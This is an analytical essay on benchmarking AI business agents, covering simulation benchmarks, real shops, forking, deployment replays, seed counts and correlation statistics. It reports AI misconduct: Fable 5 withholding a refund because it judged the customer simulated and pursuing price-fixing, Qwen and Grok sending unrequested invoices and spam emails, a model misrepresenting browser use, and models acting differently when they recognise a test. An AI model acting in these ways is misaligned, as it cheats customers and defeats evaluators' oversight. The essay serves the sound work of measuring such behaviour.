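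The rule also sets a low standard in CEO-Bench. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that a perfect manager could finish with $2.2 billion. The rule earned less than 1% of that, so a future model could beat it easily and still manage the company badly.

### How many seeds are enough

Results vary because markets differ and because a model behaves differently each time in the same market. If M is the variance between markets and W is the variance between runs in the same market, the squared standard error of an average over s seeds with r runs each is

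M/s + W/(s × r)

Adding runs under the same seed reduces only the second term. Suppose both sources of variation have a standard deviation of $100,000 and the evaluator can do 30 runs. A single run has a standard error of $141,000. Thirty runs under one seed reduce it only to $102,000, while one run under each of 30 seeds reduces it to $26,000. Using a new seed for every run, and the same set of seeds for every model, is usually best.

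All the CEO-Bench runs used seed 42, so they show how much each model's luck and choices varied in one version of the software market, but not how the ranking would change in another. CEO Arena's results show that repeating a single seed can mislead. Sol consistently cost its rivals about $330,000 when Yan and colleagues repeated seed 11, but under seed 29 the rivals gained $197,000.

Three seeds are also too few to establish an effect like Sol's, which averaged −$221,000 for rivals, with a standard deviation of about $375,000 between seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the evaluator would need around 23 seeds, each with one market run with Sol and one with the rule. The standard deviation is itself a rough estimate from three seeds, so the number of seeds needed could be much higher or lower.

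Determining which model ranks first on Vending-Bench 2 would take about 20 runs per model if the published spread is the standard deviation of single runs, and nearly 100 if it is the standard error of the average. At $810 a run, GPT-6 Astra's runs alone would cost about $16,000 in the first case and $78,000 in the second. A company about to put the winner in charge of real shops could easily afford that, though it is expensive for a leaderboard.

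### Human players

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year on Vending-Bench 2, according to Epoch AI. Gemini 4 Carbon earned about a quarter of that. Andon Labs calculated the estimate from earnings of about $206 a day for 302 days once the business is running well. No person had to negotiate with suppliers or remember deliveries to earn that amount, so it is better understood as a target than as a human score.

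The original Vending-Bench had a much lower human baseline of $844, and leading models were earning thousands of dollars, according to the company IntuitionLabs. The two versions differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a reader who saw only one version's results would conclude either that AI had long since overtaken people at running vending machines or that it was far behind, depending on the version.

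CEO-Bench and CEO Arena include no human scores in their results. Collecting them would be slow, because a person would have to make decisions for more than 70 simulated weeks. A business owner who played only once would also still be learning the program. A useful human baseline would need several experienced managers, some practice runs and the same seeds as the models. Until someone collects one, these tests can rank models against each other and against rules, but they can't show whether an owner should replace a human manager.

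### How far the designers decide who wins

The same model can appear to manage well in one simulation and badly in another. Claude Opus 4.7 multiplied its starting money almost 22 times in Vending-Bench 2, but even its best run of CEO-Bench lost 93% of the starting money. Chen and colleagues note that success in Vending-Bench builds up fairly steadily, whereas their simulated software company in CEO-Bench has to make large investments that pay back much later. Each simulation is realistic for some kind of business, but not for business in general.

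Chen and colleagues varied the competitor's strength in a simulation where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a company. The task was generally easier against a weaker competitor and much easier with none. Whether a model finishes with more than $1 million therefore depends partly on how strong the designers made the competitor.

The end date also affects the results, because CEO-Bench's score counts cash and gives no value to a working business. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, and Opus 4.8 lost all its customers even earlier, yet both ended with more cash than they started with. A buyer would pay very little for a subscription company without subscribers. If the score had included the value of the remaining customers, Fable 5, which kept a smaller customer base into the final week, would have had a larger lead. CEO Arena also gives no value to capacity, knowledge or reputation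 at the end.

The designers also decide which skills the simulation rewards. In Vending-Bench another AI model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier may reward promises that a real one would dismiss. They replaced almost all such judgements with explicit rules, which an agent can't change by persuasion. But their rules reduce the product to a single measure of quality, so an agent can't profit from an idea for a new product. CEO Arena leaves out loans, hiring, regulation and any messages between the companies.

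The choice of harness can also change the result. Chen and colleagues used a simple harness of their own for the main results. When they ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI make for these models, both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that the tools' built-in instructions, which were written for software engineering, caused this.

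Designers can find out how much their assumptions matter by changing them and ranking the models again. When Yan and colleagues changed one small assumption, giving leftover stock no value, the order of all nine candidates stayed the same. They haven't tested other patterns of demand, longer delays, noisier information or companies with less cash. A more demanding test would draw all these settings at random from plausible ranges, so that each seed produced a different kind of market as well as different luck. If a model still came first in most of these markets, its success would depend less on any one designer's idea of how a business works.

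## Whether simulated results hold in real businesses

A model can come first in many kinds of simulated market and still do badly in a real shop. Real customers may do things the simulation's designers never thought of, and the model may act differently if it can tell that the customers are real. Testing the model in a real business avoids both problems, but the evaluator then has only one history to judge, which Petersson calls the N=1 problem.

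### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it or that its surroundings are simulated. Claude Fable 5 showed it on Vending-Bench in June 2026. When a customer wanted a refund for a defective item, the model reasoned that it could "reasonably skip" the payment because customers were part of the simulation. Petersson called this fair enough, since it hurt nobody. But an evaluator can't tell from this behavior whether the model would cheat a real customer.

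A model that suspects it is in a simulation may score higher or lower than it would in a real business. If it withholds refunds only from customers it considers imaginary, it will earn more in the simulation than in a real shop. If it suspects its honesty is being tested, it may behave better than it would at work and earn less. When some models do the first and others the second, their ranking can change as well as their scores.

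The evidence is mixed on how much models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. In Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with Petersson and his co-founder Axel Backlund, Backlund said that a model once behaved worse after Andon Labs told it that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. Petersson also showed a chart from an Anthropic system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, and took it to mean that models behave differently the more aware they are. But *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that making tests more realistic didn't significantly change how often models cheated. Giving an AI that writes coding tests real instructions, tools and code to work with raised the tests' realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The improved tests may still have been too easy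 to recognise as tests.

Awareness of being in a simulation can't explain all of Fable 5's misconduct. Andon Labs reports that the model called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then pursued it later in the same run. It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. If the model had treated the simulation as inconsequential, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect.

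Backlund raised the opposite danger, that a model may treat a real business as a simulation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. A business agent that made this mistake might keep a real customer's money because it believed the customer was simulated.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

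Vending-Bench and a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office are the closest thing to a matched pair of simulated and real businesses. Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of the shop in early 2025 to see how the simulated research would translate to the physical world, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on almost the same code as Vending-Bench, with the simulated sales taken out, according to Backlund. The shop was still partly artificial, because Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's emails couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment.

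Claudius lost money in its first month or so, largely because of things the simulation didn't contain. The founders had expected it to study which snacks sold best, but employees messaged it to ask for unusual goods and discounts. It sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost, and kept offering a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would bear the request in mind. Vending-Bench had mostly tested ordering and pricing, but in the real shop the agent mostly needed to be able to refuse requests. Few shops have customers so keen to fool the manager, so the office may have been harder than an ordinary location.

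Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes a second phase in which weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. By then a great deal had changed:

- Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 had replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- Claudius could see what each item had cost, track its customers and browse the web.
- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote.
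- It had an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, and an AI colleague who designed merchandise.
- The business had added machines in San Francisco, New York and London.
- Employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

Any of these changes could have raised profits, so the improvement doesn't show that the newer models are better shopkeepers. Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes and that the chief executive, Seymour Cash, may have done harm. Discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour Cash arrived, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic had four machines, so it could have introduced each change at one randomly chosen machine first and compared that machine with the others.

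Anthropic also let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try the systems from both phases. This comparison was fairer because both systems served customers from the same newsroom, but many of those customers were trying to get things for free. By 2026 the business was profitable, according to Latent Space, and Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low. Project Vend therefore shows that an agent can run an office shop at a profit if people stock the shelves and rescue it from its worst mistakes. The project had no human manager for comparison, so it can't show whether a person would have earned more.

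### A shop on Union Street

Andon Labs' San Francisco shop is a more realistic test, with a three-year lease, two human employees and walk-in customers. In its first sixteen weeks, to 22 June 2026, it made 512 sales for an average of $34 each, and spent $31 of that on tokens.

The shop clearly lost money. The $1,450 that remained after token costs comes to about $90 a week, which couldn't have paid two employees, let alone the rent. But part of the loss may come from Andon Labs' own choices. Customers have to call the AI manager, Luna, to complete a purchase. Sources reports that this isn't technically necessary and that the company wants people to experience it. The calls presumably add to the token bill, and an owner who cared only about profit would drop them.

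As at the Stockholm café, the shop's accounts can't show which model managed best, because conditions changed along with the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the shop first, then Opus 4.7, then Opus 4.8, and interest in it may have been fading. Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, 13 days in, that novelty brings people in only once. Opus 4.7 had done far better than Opus 4.8 in Vending-Bench 2. If the two had taken turns running the shop in random order, Andon Labs would have had some evidence on whether that lead held in a real business.

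Backlund suggests in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* that Luna can do each task but may lack some strategic element needed to make a profit. That could explain the poor sales, but so could an unsuitable location. Andon Labs could test this by having an experienced shopkeeper choose the products for a few months while Luna did everything else.

### Seven agents with real bank accounts

Bottleneck Labs told the seven agents in its 72-hour trial to make as much money as they could, but none earned anything from a customer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check programmers' code, and emailed so many of them that its email providers blocked it. It then sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company Stripe would deliver invoices by email. Grok 4.5 sent $81 in unrequested invoices and repeatedly emailed job seekers whose addresses it had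 collected from a public forum. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices.

These invoices show that agents can also cheat outside a simulation. Qwen considered whether sending an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive, then decided it was a legitimate sales action, much as Fable 5 had justified price-fixing. But each model ran only once, so the trial can't show how often Qwen would do this, or whether the five agents that sent no invoices ever would.

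Zero revenue is weak evidence about the agents' ability to sell, because the seven businesses had only 11 genuine visitors in total. Even at the 4% purchase rate that Faisal gave as typical for businesses run by people, there would be a 64% chance of no sales. The agents' failure to attract visitors is more informative. Almost all the agents spent most of their time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

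GPT-5.6 Sol's record shows that simulated profits may not carry over to real businesses. It multiplied its starting money about 19 times on Vending-Bench 2, but made no sales in this trial. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which it had 24 hours to expand an existing phone app. It spent $99.50 on a campaign that paid testers to use the app and encouraged them to buy it, but brought in no new revenue. A simulated vending machine already has passers-by, while a new business has to find its customers. Some of the failure was due to the harness, whose system for issuing payment cards was broken. But the agent also lost three hours to a computer crash after failing to notice that its web browser had used up all the memory.

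### Forking a real business

Andon Labs' answer to the dilemma is to start in the real world and finish in a simulation, which it calls *forking*:

1. An agent runs a real business, and the harness saves its messages, notes and other history.
2. The evaluator picks a moment, such as the arrival of an awkward request, and copies the agent's surroundings as they were then.
3. An agent continues from that moment in the copy. Simulated people answer its messages, and nothing it does reaches the real business.
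4. The evaluator returns to the same moment and repeats the process, with the same model or a different one.

The agent's history is real, so it has little reason to suspect a simulation at first. Petersson said that a model can't possibly tell it is in one during the first few turns. On stage he cloned the San Francisco shop and asked its agent whether it was in a simulation, and the agent replied that it was running a very real store. The reply is encouraging, but a model may suspect a test without admitting it.

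In June 2026 the Andon Labs radio station run by Gemini played a listener's request for "Erika", a marching song of the German army under the Nazis, and apologised after listeners explained the song's history. To investigate, Andon Labs used forking to replay the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Gemini sometimes played the song even though its reasoning had mentioned the song's history and the need for care.

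The original incident showed only that the station could make this mistake. The replays show that the choice of model matters a great deal, because the gap between Grok and the two models that refused is too large to plausibly be luck. The exact rates are less certain. A model that would play the song 11% of the time still has about a 5% chance of refusing 25 times in a row, and Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The replays also test only one request at one moment, so they don't show how the models would respond to a different offensive song.

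An evaluator can use a fork to repeat a decision, but still has to invent what follows. Andon Labs can count how often each model plays the song, but not how many listeners would have switched off. A fork of the Stockholm café could likewise show how often each model proposes opening at seven, but any customers who came then would be simulated. The counterfactual profit is therefore still a guess. The guess gets worse the longer the simulation runs, because each invented event affects the next decision and gives the model another chance to notice something wrong.

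Forking is therefore best for decisions that people can judge without knowing the outcome, such as whether to pay a refund or send a false invoice. It can also supply examples for a blind review, where experienced buyers, for instance, could rate each model's response to the same supplier offer without knowing which model wrote it.

### Replays checked against real use

OpenAI has tested a similar method on a much larger scale. It takes real conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, removes a reply and has a new model write another. It counts how often the new model misbehaves and, after release, compares this with the rate in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, analyses about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misconduct before looking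 at the real rates.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests. The replays also predicted behaviour fairly well. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

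The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misconduct are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would not change, partly because many did stay about the same. The model also used a web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 21 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replayed environment and the real one, and found that changes in what users asked mattered less.

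Designers can make tests of business agents more realistic by improving the simulated environment. In a study of coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, the imitation passed as real in 11.6% of comparisons. When the imitating model could consult the original code and records of past responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that nobody could tell the two apart. But computer tools are easier to imitate than customers, and the main forecasts covered only one reply at a time, so they don't show that anyone can predict a shop's profits over a year.

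### Do simulated rankings predict real ones?

Nobody has shown that the model that earns most in a simulated business will also earn most in a real one. The café's results are consistent with this idea. GPT-5.5 ranked third on Vending-Bench 2 in mid-2026, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the café's results improved after GPT-5.5 took over. But with only two models, the real ranking would match the simulated one half the time by chance, and conditions at the café had also changed.

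A proper study would use many similar small businesses, such as office vending machines. The evaluators would first run every model in the simulation and publish the ranking. They would then randomly assign the models to real machines, using the same harness, and keep each model version unchanged for several months. A human manager or a fixed rule would run some of the machines instead. Finally, the evaluators would correlate the models' simulated profits with their real profits, after subtracting token costs and unpaid debts.

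Luck in either setting makes this correlation look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of simulated averages × reliability of real averages)

Reliability is the share of the variation in the averages that comes from lasting differences between models. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and the simulated averages have a reliability of 0.9. Suppose also that monthly profit in real offices has a standard deviation of $200 between models and $600 between machines run by the same model. The table compares two possible studies.

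| Study | Total machines | Reliability of real averages | Expected correlation | Correlation needed for significance | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 models, 36 machines each | 288 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 45% |
| 20 models, 9 machines each | 180 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 69% |

The second study is better and needs fewer machines, because each model adds a new point to the comparison, but it is still far larger than anything tried so far. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines and six models, with total sales of just over $14,000. If each model had stayed at one or two machines, nobody could have told whether differences in results came from the models or the offices.

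Andon Labs could begin with a cheaper check that needs only its existing shop. Every Monday, it would copy the shop into a simulation and have the model that manages the real shop run the coming week 100 times. If the simulated customers are realistic, the real week's sales should fall within the middle 90% of the simulated results about nine times out of ten. After 20 weeks, the company would have a fair idea whether its simulation can predict the shop's sales under the current manager, but not whether it could do so under a different one.

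Evaluators should also compare misconduct in simulations and in real businesses, separately from profit. Simulations may well be a better guide to misconduct than to profit, because whether an agent sends a false invoice depends mostly on the model, while profit also depends on the customers. If so, a company could use simulations to rule out dishonest models even before simulations were reliable enough to identify the most profitable one.
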